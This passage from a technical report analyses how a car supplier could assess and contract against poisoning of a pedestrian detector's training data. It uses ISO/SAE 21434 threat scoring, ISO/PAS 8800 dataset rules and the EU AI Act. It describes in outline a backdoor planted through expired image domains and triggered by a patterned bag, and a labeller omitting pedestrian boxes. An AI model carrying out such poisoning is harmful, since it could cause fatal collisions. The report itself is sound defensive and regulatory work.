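- Clause 8 requires continuing collection of security information, such as news of a compromised training package.
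- Clause 10 covers the development and verification of components, including the detector.
- Clause 15 contains the TARA methods.

This reading is reasonable, but a supplier could dispute it, and the next edition is unlikely to settle the matter soon. Krzeszewski (2025), who co-convenes the responsible working group, reports in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* that the scope will stay the same, with external systems still excluded and references added to other standards that apply to them. He expected development to start in 2026 and take at least three years.

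### From assets to threat scenarios

A TARA starts by identifying assets, the things worth protecting, and the property of each that matters. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026) notes that data can be an asset, just as a system or component can, so the supplier can list its datasets as assets. The table gives one threat scenario for each asset in the example.

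| Asset | Property | Threat scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Raw images | Integrity | Someone adds or replaces images before labelling |
| Labels | Correctness | A labeller leaves the boxes off people who carry the patterned bag |
| Backbone | Integrity | An outsider poisons the public images its publisher trains on |
| Training code | Integrity | A compromised software package changes labels during training |
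| Weights | Integrity | Someone swaps the file before delivery |

An authorised labeller who assigns wrong labels does not violate integrity, so an analyst who lists only that property could conclude that no threat exists. The labels need a different property. The standard defines a cybersecurity property as an attribute that can be worth protecting, and gives confidentiality, integrity and availability only as examples. The analyst can therefore protect correctness, meaning that the labels match the agreed guidelines.

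Analysts next identify damage scenarios, the harmful consequences for road users. The obvious one here is that the car does not brake and kills a pedestrian. A different backdoor could make the detector report a person who isn't there, so that the car brakes hard and the driver behind runs into it. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) explains that analysts rate each scenario as negligible, moderate, major or severe in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy). They derive the safety rating from ISO 26262, and a likely death is rated severe.

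### Two attack paths, scored

Analysts then rate the feasibility of each attack path, meaning how easily someone could carry it out, as high, medium, low or very low. The standard does not prescribe a method, but Annex G offers three examples. The most detailed is the attack-potential method, which adds up points for five kinds of effort. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) reproduces the example values.

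| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |

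More points mean a harder attack. A sum of 0 to 13 gives high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

On the first path, an outsider buys expired domains that hosted images in a public dataset and serves altered images from them. The model publisher downloads these images and trains the backbone on them. The supplier then fine-tunes the backbone, but the backdoor remains in the model used in the car. On the second path, an employee of the labelling firm leaves the boxes off several hundred pedestrians, and the supplier accepts the delivery. Both paths end with someone carrying the bag in front of a car. The inputs below are illustrative judgements, not measurements.

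| Factor | Outsider | Points | Labeller | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Six months to design images whose effect survives fine-tuning | 17 | A week to leave out the boxes | 1 |
| Expertise | Expert in machine learning | 6 | Proficient | 3 |
| Knowledge | Restricted: which backbone the supplier uses | 3 | Restricted: the labelling guidelines | 3 |
| Window | Moderate: before the publisher's download | 4 | Easy: edits labels every working day | 1 |
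| Equipment | Standard: rented computing time | 0 | Standard: an office computer | 0 |
| Sum | Very low feasibility | 30 | High feasibility | 8 |

The last step combines feasibility and impact into a risk value from 1 to 5. In the standard's example matrix, severe impact gives a value of 2 if feasibility is very low, 3 if low, 4 if medium and 5 if high. The outsider's path therefore has a risk value of 2, and the labeller's has a value of 5.

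Suppose the supplier's pipeline stays the same, but someone publishes a working recipe for the first attack, so that the next attacker needs only a month. The elapsed-time score drops from 17 to 4 and the sum from 30 to 17. Feasibility rises from very low to medium, and the risk value doubles to 4.

The second rating is just as sensitive. If the labelling firm spreads the images so widely that no employee sees more than a small random share, the window of opportunity is rated "difficult", which adds 9 points. If the attacker also needs to know the supplier's secret review rules, knowledge is rated "strictly confidential", which adds another 8.

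| Case | Sum | Feasibility | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider, first to attempt it | 30 | Very low | 2 |
| Outsider with a published recipe | 17 | Medium | 4 |
| Labeller with ordinary access | 8 | High | 5 |
| Labeller who sees few of the images | 17 | Medium | 4 |
| Labeller who sees few images and needs the secret review rules | 25 | Very low | 2 |

The last row overstates the protection from secrecy. Breier and Hou rate knowledge as public unless evidence shows that an attacker needs controlled information. A labeller may not need the review rules, because a supplier that checks one image in twenty would see only about 15 of 300 altered images and could attribute them to unclear guidelines. With zero points for knowledge, the sum is 14 and feasibility is medium.

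For each risk, the company then chooses to avoid, reduce, share or retain it. Dividing up the images reduces the risk from the labeller. The supplier could avoid the risk from the outsider by using a backbone trained only on images it controls, or it could retain that risk, rated 2, and record its reasons as a cybersecurity claim. That claim would hold only while no recipe for the attack is published, so someone has to watch for one. Parts of a recipe already exist. Carlini and colleagues described buying domains, and other researchers have built backbones whose backdoors survive fine-tuning, but nobody appears to have published the whole chain from an expired domain to a pedestrian detector.

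### How well the scores fit poisoning

The feasibility factors derive from ISO/IEC 18045, a method for evaluating product security, and suit an attacker who has a device to work on. Elapsed time, for example, covers finding a vulnerability and developing and applying an exploit. It is unclear whether two years of waiting for the finished car also count. If they do, even an outsider with a published recipe scores 32 points and drops back to very low feasibility. The method also has no factor for the chance that the attack fails, although a poisoner may have only one attempt at each version of the dataset.

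The large jump in the time scale adds to the problem. An older scale from the European research project EVITA, which Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe, gives 10 points instead of 17 for an attack that takes up to six months. On that scale the first outsider would score 23, so the feasibility rating would be low rather than very low, and the risk value would be 3.

Changing the method has an even larger effect. A simpler example in Annex G considers only how remotely the attacker can act, and rates network access as high and physical access as very low. Buying a domain requires only network access, so the outsider's feasibility becomes high. An analyst who focuses on the person carrying the bag would call the same path physical and rate it very low. For hardware attacks, Breier and Hou similarly found that the attack-potential method could give one path any of the four ratings, depending on the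 assumed attacker. They also cite Schröder and Breier, who concluded from work on machine-learning models in automated driving that an attacker's effort cannot be expressed as a single value.

Published ratings of poisoning do not resolve these differences. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) rate the feasibility of uploading manipulated images into a training set as high, with the explanation "easy injection". They don't score the five factors or distinguish between an outsider and a labeller, and they acknowledge that their risk levels are their own judgement. Incident records provide little evidence for correcting such judgements. For *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) collected 93 threats of all kinds to machine learning,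 55 of which came from research papers rather than incident databases.

A feasibility rating describes how easy an attack would be for someone who attempts it, not how likely anyone is to attempt it. The high rating for the labeller's attack therefore doesn't measure how many labellers would want to kill a stranger or risk prison. Readers of a TARA can easily miss this, because a risk value of 5 looks like a prediction.

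Another weakness is that the impact scale already counts one death as severe, so a backdoor in a million cars gets the same safety rating as a tampered sensor in one. EVITA's scale had a higher level for fatal injuries in several vehicles, which would separate the two cases. Breier and Hou account for scale with a measure they call leverage, which is extended if one successful attack helps against other vehicles. When impact is severe and leverage is extended, they accept a claim of resistance only if test results support it. Their procedure excludes supply-chain tampering, but the idea would work well for a poisoned backbone, provided that a suitable test exists.

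They also score hardware attacks on the assumption that the attacker is copying a known method, because cars stay on the road for well over a decade and the method will spread. Someone copying a method can use a new hardware attack on an old car, but cannot poison a dataset after the supplier has finished training on it. The assumption therefore makes sense for poisoning mainly when the supplier keeps retraining the detector and sending out updates.

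Despite these faults, there is a good argument for using the method because it makes the supplier record who can change each asset and lists poisoning alongside the vehicle's other security risks. The labeller's path also scores as easier under most of the assumptions above, so a supplier could reasonably use the scores to decide which path to address first, as long as it reports the range of results.

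### Threat modelling made for machine learning

Several researchers have extended older security methods to cover training. In *STRIDE-AI*, Mauri and Damiani adapted Microsoft's STRIDE checklist of six kinds of threat, including spoofing and tampering. They describe how each data asset can fail, then match the failures to the threats. Their list includes assets that a vehicle engineer might leave out, such as validation data. Developers use these data to help decide when to stop training, and altering even one item might stop it too soon.

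Mauri and Damiani's case study is a system that predicts failures at an energy company's power stations. Devices at the stations sign the sensor data, which prevents an outsider from inserting false readings. But the company adds the labels later on its own platform, so the signatures don't prevent anyone there from changing the labels. Signing the camera images would leave the pedestrian detector's labels unprotected in the same way. STRIDE-AI helps find such gaps, but it doesn't solve the rating problem. For ratings, Mauri and Damiani use a scoring scheme called DREAD, and they acknowledge that its subjectivity can produce inconsistent results.

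Attack graphs help with paths that start as ordinary computer intrusions. Each node is a condition, such as "the attacker has an engineer's password", and the links show which conditions lead to others. Software can then search for every route to the asset. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) extends the attack-graph tool MulVAL with 15 machine-learning assets, from the data store to the monitoring of the deployed model. The original tool treated a training file like any other file. In the extended version, an attacker who can alter that file can also influence the model's decisions, so the graph continues beyond the computer that stores the file.

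A graph like this could show the supplier that one stolen password gives access to both the labels and the test set. To build it, however, the supplier needs a detailed description of the labelling firm's network, which the firm may refuse to provide. The tool's severity scores also come from experts' rankings of attack attributes, so the analysis still depends on expert judgement.

Standards bodies have started to adapt the scoring. ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* is an approved project to write AI-specific notes for ISO/IEC 18045, the source of the attack-potential method. In *AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem*, Wallace Ruiz of the testing company DEKRA lists data poisoning and supply-chain manipulation as threats and recommends adapting the TARA to AI. He also notes that evaluators still lack a catalogue of attack methods for AI. A catalogue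 with agreed effort levels for poisoning would probably make ratings more consistent than another checklist.

### Assurance levels and targeted attack feasibility

Another specification, ISO/SAE PAS 8475, covers what happens after the rating. ISO issued a draft in July 2026, and Breier and Hou described it in October as under publication. It develops two ideas that a carmaker could use when setting requirements for the labelling firm.

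A cybersecurity assurance level (CAL) determines how thoroughly engineers must carry out security work, much as an ASIL does for safety. ISO/SAE 21434 describes four levels in an annex, and GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025) reports that the draft PAS reduces them to three (basic, intermediate and advanced). In *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives*, Wooderson (2026) proposes that the CAL determine how independent the assessor must be. At the top level, the assessor would have to be independent of the responsible department's management, resources and release authority, as ISO 26262 requires for ASIL D.

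The CAL depends on impact and on how remotely the attacker can act, so the ambiguity described above affects it too. For severe impact, the existing annex assigns CAL2 to attacks through physical access and CAL4 to attacks over a network. The outsider's path could get either level, depending on whether the analyst focuses on the domain or the bag.

Targeted attack feasibility (TAF) is the feasibility rating that an attack path should have once protective measures are in place. Wooderson (2025), in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477*, describes it as a way for customers and suppliers to communicate how strong those measures need to be. For example, the carmaker could require label tampering to be rated low feasibility or below, which means at least 20 points. Dividing up the images raises the labeller's path only to 17, so the firm would need another measure, such as independent relabelling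 of every pedestrian image. The target is easy to put in a contract, but the firm could also meet it by scoring the path more generously, without adding any protection. TAF was due to appear in an informative annex, which contains guidance but no requirements.

### From the TARA to the hazard analysis

ISO 26262 requires companies to maintain communication between their safety and security teams. The exchange is simple in one direction, where the TARA uses the severity of a missed pedestrian from the hazard analysis to rate the safety impact.

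The security team should pass each threat scenario that could kill or injure someone to the safety team, which checks whether its hazard list includes the resulting malfunction. "No braking for a pedestrian" will already be on the list. The ASIL usually stays the same, because none of the ratings that determine it measures an attacker's effort. It may be low, since the driver is responsible for braking and can often do so in time. The same event can therefore have a severe impact rating in the TARA and a low ASIL in the hazard analysis without either team having made a mistake.

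The TARA can still change other parts of the safety analysis. If two redundant detectors share a backbone, the outsider's attack path gives the safety team a reason to record the backbone as a possible common cause of failure. If the safety case assumes that the labels are correct, the labeller's attack path shows who could make that assumption false, and the team can link the assumption to a specific security requirement, such as a limit on how many images one person labels.

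These links are easy to lose. Pavlitska and colleagues combined the hazard analysis and the TARA in one workflow with a shared description of the perception system. Poisoned training data appear on the security side, with dataset integrity monitoring as the remedy. The corresponding safety goal covers manipulation of sensor inputs and the environment but does not mention training data. A safety engineer working only from that goal would test the detector against stickers and altered signs but would have no reason to ask who labelled the images.

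## Which company answers for the data and the weights?

ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for artificial intelligence in cars, sets out how a developer should specify, build and check a training dataset. It leaves companies to agree among themselves who does the work. Carmakers and their suppliers record such agreements in two documents, one for safety and one for security. Together, these can cover most of the pedestrian detector, but not a free backbone whose publisher has no contract with anyone. Both documents can also omit tampered labels if the safety and security teams each expect the other to deal with them.

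### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds to the older standards

A publicly available specification (PAS) is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard but must replace or withdraw within six years. ISO charges 227 Swiss francs for this one. The free preview contains the introduction and table of contents, and several papers report what individual clauses require.

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 to address malfunctions. ISO's August 2024 draft named the adapted parts as Part 4 (system development), Part 6 (software) and Part 8 (supporting processes). Part 8 contains the rules for dividing safety work between companies, but the draft's annex on gaps in ISO 26262 has headings only for Parts 4 and 6. ISO/PAS 8800 also extends ISO 21448 to address networks that are not good enough at their task. It adds a model of how root causes lead to wrong outputs, which developers use to derive safety requirements.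 They still carry out the hazard analysis under the older standards.

The ISO document covers the trained model in the car but not the development of AI that stays outside the car. It therefore doesn't cover a public model that proposes or checks labels, although ISO allows developers to use the document as a reference where no other guidance exists.

ISO/TS 5083 is a separate specification for automated driving. ISO describes its Annex B as an application of ISO/PAS 8800 to such systems. The specification would cover a detector in a self-driving car, but not the same detector used for emergency braking in a car that a person drives. Because Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 rather than replacing it, the limits described below probably apply to automated driving too.

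ISO's catalogue lists ISO/PAS 8800 as due for revision. ISO's *New work items* (2026) includes a proposed Part 1 on definitions and concepts, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* (2026) describes that part as the first of a planned series. In March 2026 the project was at stage 00.00, meaning ISO had only received the proposal. For now, companies can cite only the 2024 edition in their contracts.

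### What the dataset lifecycle requires

Hawkins (2025) describes the data clause in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example for the British standards body BSI. The clause requires developers to define a lifecycle for their datasets and identify the data properties that matter for safety. They must also look for weaknesses in the data, find the root causes, and write dataset requirements that prevent or reduce those weaknesses. Each dataset requirement must be traceable to a safety requirement.

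The lifecycle is V-shaped. Developers work down one side from requirements to a finished dataset, then up the other, checking the result against each earlier step. The table follows the six phases that Abbaspour and colleagues describe. Its last column lists what the supplier of the pedestrian detector could request from a firm that sells it images or labels.

| Phase | Purpose | Possible request to the firm |
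|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Specify the content and quality of the data | Confirm that the labelling guidelines are clear, including for construction workers |
| Design | Choose sources, collection methods and metadata | State where each recording comes from and which tools propose labels |
| Implementation | Collect, generate and label the data | Use trained labellers and log every change |
| Verification | Check that the data meet the specification | Provide the results of internal reviews and allow a second review |
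| Validation | Check that the data suit their intended use | Explain known gaps, such as few night scenes |
| Maintenance | Monitor and update the data | Report errors found after delivery and keep old versions |

Safety analysis accompanies the first three phases. Abbaspour and colleagues recommend four established methods, including the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which engineers apply guidewords such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of a process. For labelling, "no" gives "a pedestrian has no box". The engineers then list possible causes, such as an unclear guideline, a tired labeller or a software error. They could easily add a labeller who omits the box on purpose, but only if one of them thinks of it.

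Abbaspour and colleagues also list nine dataset properties from ISO/PAS 8800: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. The preview does not define them, so a buyer who puts these words in a contract should also write down what they mean. Four of them matter most for poisoning:

- Integrity, in the strict sense, would require the labelling firm to show that nobody without authority changed the files. Abbaspour and colleagues use the word more loosely, in a requirement that every image have annotations.
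- Traceability would require a record of which labeller worked on each image, and of which dataset version contains it. The supplier needs such a record to find the rest of a dishonest employee's work.
- Verifiability would require the firm to deliver labels in a form that someone else can check, together with the guidelines in force at the time. Without them, a reviewer cannot tell whether a missing box was an error.
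- Independence concerns leakage between datasets, for example when neighbouring video frames end up in both the training and the test set. A supplier should extend it to people. If the same employee omits the boxes in both sets, the test will count the detector's failures as correct answers.

Because "integrity" is also used more loosely, readers may learn little about tampering from a published claim of integrity. Abbaspour and colleagues rate the public driving datasets KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo Open as explicitly addressing integrity, but that rating is not evidence that anyone looked for deliberate changes.

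Hawkins shows how a developer might meet the data clause, using the example of a detector for British traffic signs built from about 52,000 images recorded in Germany. The developer removes signs that do not exist in Britain, trains the labellers and checks a random sample of the bounding boxes they draw. People who took no part in development create the dataset for final verification. These are sensible controls against honest mistakes, and using separate people for the verification data would also make it harder for one dishonest labeller to corrupt both training and testing.

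However, the detector starts from the weights of a network previously used in an autonomous truck. Hawkins justifies this on the grounds that the driving scenes are similar and the detector needs less training. He does not discuss where the truck's network came from or whether anyone examined it for a backdoor. A developer could therefore follow a published example closely and never ask who trained the pretrained network, although the example covers only part of ISO/PAS 8800 and so doesn't show that the specification permits this omission.

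### How far ISO/PAS 8800 covers deliberate corruption

The public material suggests that deliberate corruption is at most a side issue. The scope covers only errors and insufficient outputs, and ISO describes the safety analysis as focused on insufficiencies. No heading in the list of contents mentions attacks, poisoning or security, and the introduction's table of five related publications does not include ISO/SAE 21434. The clauses may still contain a note or an example about attackers, but checking that requires the paid text.

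Two requirements could apply to a poisoned dataset. Developers must look for the root causes of dataset weaknesses, and a missing box is a weakness whether or not the labeller left it out on purpose. According to Hawkins, they must also verify the AI system to gain confidence "in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". A backdoor is functionality that the developer did not intend. A carmaker could therefore ask its supplier what evidence it has that the system contains no such functionality, and reject an answer based only on accuracy for ordinary images. But the requirement, as Hawkins reports it, does not specify how thoroughly the supplier must check.

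### The two interface agreements

ISO 26262-8 requires a development interface agreement (DIA) when a customer and supplier share safety work. In the DIA, the two companies name their safety managers, adapt the safety lifecycle to the project, and decide who carries out each activity. They also list the information and work products they will exchange, and agree on the tools and methods they need to work together. The customer first assesses whether the supplier can do the work, and the two then agree on the DIA while planning the project. A supply agreement covers the period after production begins, including how each company reports safety-related events to the other.

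The security counterpart is the cybersecurity interface agreement in clause 7 of ISO/SAE 21434. It names contacts, divides the security activities, lists what the companies will share, and sets milestones and the end date for security support. The standard recommends that the companies agree on it before the shared work starts. It also recommends a responsibility matrix, and an annex gives an example that uses letters to show who is responsible for a task, who approves it, who supports it, and whom to inform or consult.

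The safety managers of both companies usually sign the DIA, and their security leads sign the other agreement. The companies often attach both agreements to the purchase contract, because an engineering document alone may not give the customer a remedy if the supplier fails to perform.

Each agreement binds only the two companies that make it. The carmaker has one pair of agreements with the supplier, and the supplier needs another pair with the labelling firm. The carmaker therefore cannot inspect the labelling firm's records unless the supplier has obtained that right for the carmaker. A labelling firm may also object that it sells a service and does not develop any part of the car. The supplier can avoid this dispute by writing the specific duties into the labelling contract, whatever the document is called.

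### A division of work for the pedestrian detector

The table shows one reasonable way to divide responsibility, though no standard prescribes it. The last column applies only if the publisher has agreed to a contract. "Answers for" marks the company that has to fix a problem.

| Item | Carmaker | Supplier | Labelling firm | Model publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data origin | Answers for its fleet recordings | Answers for data it buys or generates, and keeps the full inventory | Reports unexpected or altered files | Discloses its pretraining data and download dates |
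| Labels | Approves the guidelines | Answers to the carmaker for accepted labels, and has a sample relabelled | Answers to the supplier for its labels, and logs every change | No role |
| Backbone | Approves the choice | Answers for selecting and examining it | No role | Answers for the published weights |
| Training run | Reviews the evidence | Answers for code, software packages, settings and data versions | No role | Keeps records of its own pretraining |
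| Weights | Answers for installing the approved file | Answers for the delivered file | No role | Announces any replacement of the published file |
| Retraining | Approves each release | Answers for repeating the checks on new data and weights | Labels new data on the same terms | States how long it will support the backbone |
| Incident notice | Decides what to do about cars on the road | Identifies affected versions and informs the carmaker | Reports suspected tampering, including by its own staff | Informs its customers of a compromise |

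The labels row lists two responsible companies because the contracts form a chain. The carmaker deals with the supplier, which can then make a claim against the labelling firm. If the supplier could pass responsibility down without checking the labels, the carmaker would depend entirely on a firm it has no contract with.

Retraining needs its own row because the original approval does not cover a changed detector. Qualcomm engineers Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) summarize ISO/PAS 8800 in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* and report that a modified AI system needs new approval before release. The supplier should therefore treat a new batch of labels or a new backbone version as a change to the product, even when the source code stays the same.

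Suppose the labelling firm discovers that an employee deliberately removed boxes two years ago. It has to find every image she edited and tell the supplier. The supplier then has to work out which dataset versions contain those images, which training runs used those versions, and which weights files came out of them. The carmaker has to find the cars that run those files. If a record linking any of these steps is missing, the companies must either treat every car with the detector as affected or guess. A contract should require the labelling firm to keep its logs for as long as the cars may need support, which is much longer than a labelling project lasts.

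### When the publisher signs nothing

For a free backbone, the last column of the table is empty. The supplier downloads the model, and the publisher may not know that the supplier exists. Common open-source licences provide the material "as is" and disclaim warranties. The ISO 26262 clause on interface agreements offers little help, because it does not apply to standard components or to work that gives the other company no responsibility for safety.

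ISO/SAE 21434's rule for off-the-shelf components fits this case better. The company using the component must collect the available security documentation, decide whether it is sufficient, and do any missing work itself. For a backbone, that could mean examining the weights, although the supplier cannot reconstruct a pretraining data history that the publisher never recorded.

The supplier has three realistic ways to fill the column. It can take over the publisher's duties, keep its own copy of the exact version it examined, and assign an employee to watch for reports of a compromise. It can pay a company to maintain a backbone and take responsibility for it. Or it can pretrain one itself, which gives it control over the records but is expensive. The carmaker should insist that the agreement state which option the supplier chose, since a blank cell usually means that nobody is doing the work.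 A signature alone is not enough, because a company that sells support for a model it did not train may be unable to say what went into it.

### When safety and security leave the work to each other

Label tampering can easily fall outside both agreements. The safety team may regard it as an attack and leave it to the security team. The security team may regard wrong labels as a quality problem or argue that the labelling platform is outside the scope of ISO/SAE 21434. Each agreement can then cover everything its team considers in scope, even though neither includes a check for deliberate omissions in the labels.

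The way standards bodies divide the subject encourages this. Wooderson and colleagues discuss poisoning under security risks and ISO/PAS 8800 under safety standards. The survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) similarly lists the ISO/IEC 5259 series for data quality and ISO/IEC 27090, then still under development, for threats to AI systems. The European standards body ETSI's report *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* treats the integrity of training data as a supply-chain problem, from data sources to deployment, but it is not specific to vehicles.

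The simplest remedy is a single responsibility table attached to both agreements, with one named owner for each row. The owner of the labels row could be a safety engineer or a security engineer, as long as that person has access to both the safety and security analyses. The companies can test the table by asking, for example, who would notice if the boxes around 300 pedestrians went missing from the labels next week. If the safety manager and the security lead give different names, they need to correct the table.

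Another gap can arise when a hazard receives no ASIL. Companies handle the components concerned under ordinary quality management and may never ask their suppliers for a DIA. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues describe a feature for hands-free motorway driving that could switch on by mistake on a nearby road. The scenario rates no ASIL, partly because it is uncommon and the driver remains responsible. ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the remaining risk, because someone could be hurt and might not be able to prevent it. Abbaspour and colleagues argue that AI perception components need this analysis whatever their ASIL. A carmaker could use the same test to decide when to require a responsibility table, since an attacker may target a component regardless of its rating.

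### When confidentiality prevents an audit

A carmaker may have a contractual right to evidence but no right to see the data behind it. The supplier may regard its dataset as its most valuable trade secret, especially if it sells similar detectors to competing carmakers. A labelling firm that works for several suppliers cannot let one see the others' projects. Street images also contain faces and number plates, which restricts who may receive copies.

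An independent assessor can solve part of this problem by signing a confidentiality agreement, working on the supplier's premises, and giving the carmaker only the findings. To go beyond reviewing paperwork, the assessor should choose the images to check and have someone outside the original labelling firm relabel them.

The contract should state how many images the assessor may check, because that largely determines what the audit can find. If a share p of the images is altered and the assessor checks n images at random, the chance of seeing at least one altered image is

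1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 500 of 100,000 images are altered, a random sample of 600 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 250 of ten million are altered, the assessor would need to sample about 120,000 images for the same chance. The assessor also needs the change logs to check whether any missing boxes trace back to one person. A supplier that refuses to share images could still agree to provide these logs with names replaced by codes.

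If the supplier refuses any independent examination, the carmaker can reject the component, or accept it and document what nobody checked. It could also commission its own test set from a different labelling firm. This would reveal poor performance and some crude tampering, but probably not a backdoor.

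## What does European law require against poisoning?

The EU's AI Act requires measures against data poisoning and model poisoning "where appropriate". This duty does not apply directly to passenger cars, and the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of July 2026, removed industrial robots from its direct scope too. The duty will apply to many medical devices, but not before August 2028. A separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, covers industrial robots but not passenger cars or medical devices.

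### What Article 15(5) asks for

Most of the duties in the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), usually called the AI Act, concern "high-risk" AI systems. These include any system that is a safety component of a product listed in the Act's Annex I, or is itself such a product, if the law on that product requires an outside body to assess it. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name.

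Article 15(5), on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter the systems' use, outputs or performance. Technical solutions must suit the circumstances and risks and, where appropriate, include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data or on "pre-trained components used in training".

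"Where appropriate" could mean that a provider may leave out a measure only if the attack cannot happen, for example because the system learns nothing from data. A broader reading would also let the provider leave out a measure that costs too much or works too poorly. The requirement that solutions suit the risks favours the broader reading. Even so, the provider has to describe its cybersecurity measures in the technical documentation, so an authority can ask why one is missing. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded backbone could hardly reply that model poisoning is irrelevant to its system.

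The words "unauthorised third parties" are hard to apply to the labeller who leaves out boxes. She has permission to edit labels, so a provider could argue that she exploited no vulnerability. The better argument is that nobody authorised her to change what the detector does. *Recital 76*, on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's site, supports this, since it refers to "malicious third parties" and lists training datasets among their possible targets. (Recitals explain a law's purpose but create no duties.) A provider that corrupts its own model to pass a test is not a third party, so this paragraph of the law does not cover it.

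"Pre-trained components used in training" clearly includes a backbone. A weights file that someone swaps after training falls under the general duty of resilience instead. The phrase could be read to include or exclude a public model that only proposes labels.

Article 15 sets no numerical requirements, such as a maximum attack success rate or a minimum share of images to check. It also treats attacks separately from errors and faults, which paragraph 4 covers. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that adversarial and non-adversarial causes can both affect the training data. If a labeller omits 300 boxes, the applicable paragraph depends on the labeller's motive, which the provider may never learn. With a single procedure for both cases, the provider would not have to decide which paragraph applies.

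### Data governance under Article 10

Article 10 covers training, validation and test datasets. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires suitable data practices, including for origin, labelling and cleaning. The datasets must be representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete".

The article does not mention tampering. But a box deliberately left out of the labels is still an error, so a provider that never checks its labels would struggle to comply. A provider that reviews them carefully could probably comply and still miss an attack.

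Whether Article 10 covers a backbone's pretraining data is less clear. The Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters. The web images used to pretrain the backbone arguably meet that definition, because fine-tuning starts from the weights they produced. Article 10 also requires providers to identify data gaps that prevent compliance and to work out how to address them. If the publisher kept no record of those images, an honest provider would list the missing record as a gap.

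### Written agreements and the open-source exception

Under Article 25(4), the provider must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process for the high-risk system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Labelling is a service, so the provider would need an agreement with a labelling firm. The European Commission's *Article 25* page gives the current wording.

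The original text did not list AI models. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, read "components" as including them, and the Omnibus added them by name the following month. The Omnibus also made breaches of this paragraph punishable by the Act's middle tier of fines, which for large companies reaches €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Datasets are still not on the list. A company that sells recordings could claim that it supplies nothing on the list, although recital 88 suggests a wider reading because it describes suppliers who contribute to training and testing.

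The paragraph exempts third parties that publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence, unless they publish a general-purpose AI model. The exemption probably still covers other AI models published under such a licence, although a strict reader could conclude otherwise because the Omnibus inserted "AI model" into the duty but not into the exemption. The exemption excludes general-purpose models from a list that ends with "components", and that exclusion would be pointless if a model could not be a component.

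The pedestrian detector's backbone would therefore probably be exempt. It is unlikely to count as a general-purpose model because the Commission's 2025 guidelines use the ability to generate text, speech, images or video as a criterion, and the backbone only extracts features from street images.

According to the European Commission's *Recital 89* page, the law should only encourage open-source developers to publish documentation such as model cards and data sheets. The AI Act therefore does not require the publisher of an open-source backbone to sign anything. This exemption does not cover the provider, who still has to satisfy Article 15 without the publisher's help. A publisher that gives weights away but forbids commercial use would not qualify, since that is not an open-source licence.

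### When the duties start

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. The table also lists the dates of the two other laws discussed below.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, the EU's new law on machine safety |
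| 2 December 2027 | Articles 10, 15 and 25 of the AI Act for the uses in its Annex III, such as safety components in electricity supply |
| 11 December 2027 | The main requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 10, 15 and 25 for high-risk systems in Annex I products, such as medical devices, and new AI requirements for machinery |

A manufacturer that sells the first unit of a product before the relevant date can also keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The law does not specify whether retraining on new images counts as a significant change. If it doesn't, a manufacturer could retrain a product first sold in 2028 on a poisoned batch of labels in 2030, and Article 15 would still not apply.

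### The draft standard prEN 18282

Article 15 leaves the detail to standards. If a provider follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The standard intended for Article 15(5) is CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*. The European standards bodies submitted it on 7 May 2026 for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote on a draft. The catalogue entry shows that the draft reached this stage more than eight months late, and it gives a planned publication date of 12 January 2027. Late standards were one of the main reasons the legislators gave for postponing the high-risk rules.

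The draft has a clause on each of the five kinds of measure in Article 15(5), first for data poisoning and again for model poisoning. The free preview gives only the headings of these clauses, so the examples in the table are illustrations for the pedestrian detector, not taken from the draft. The detector's supplier could use the draft voluntarily, since it can also apply to systems outside the high-risk class.

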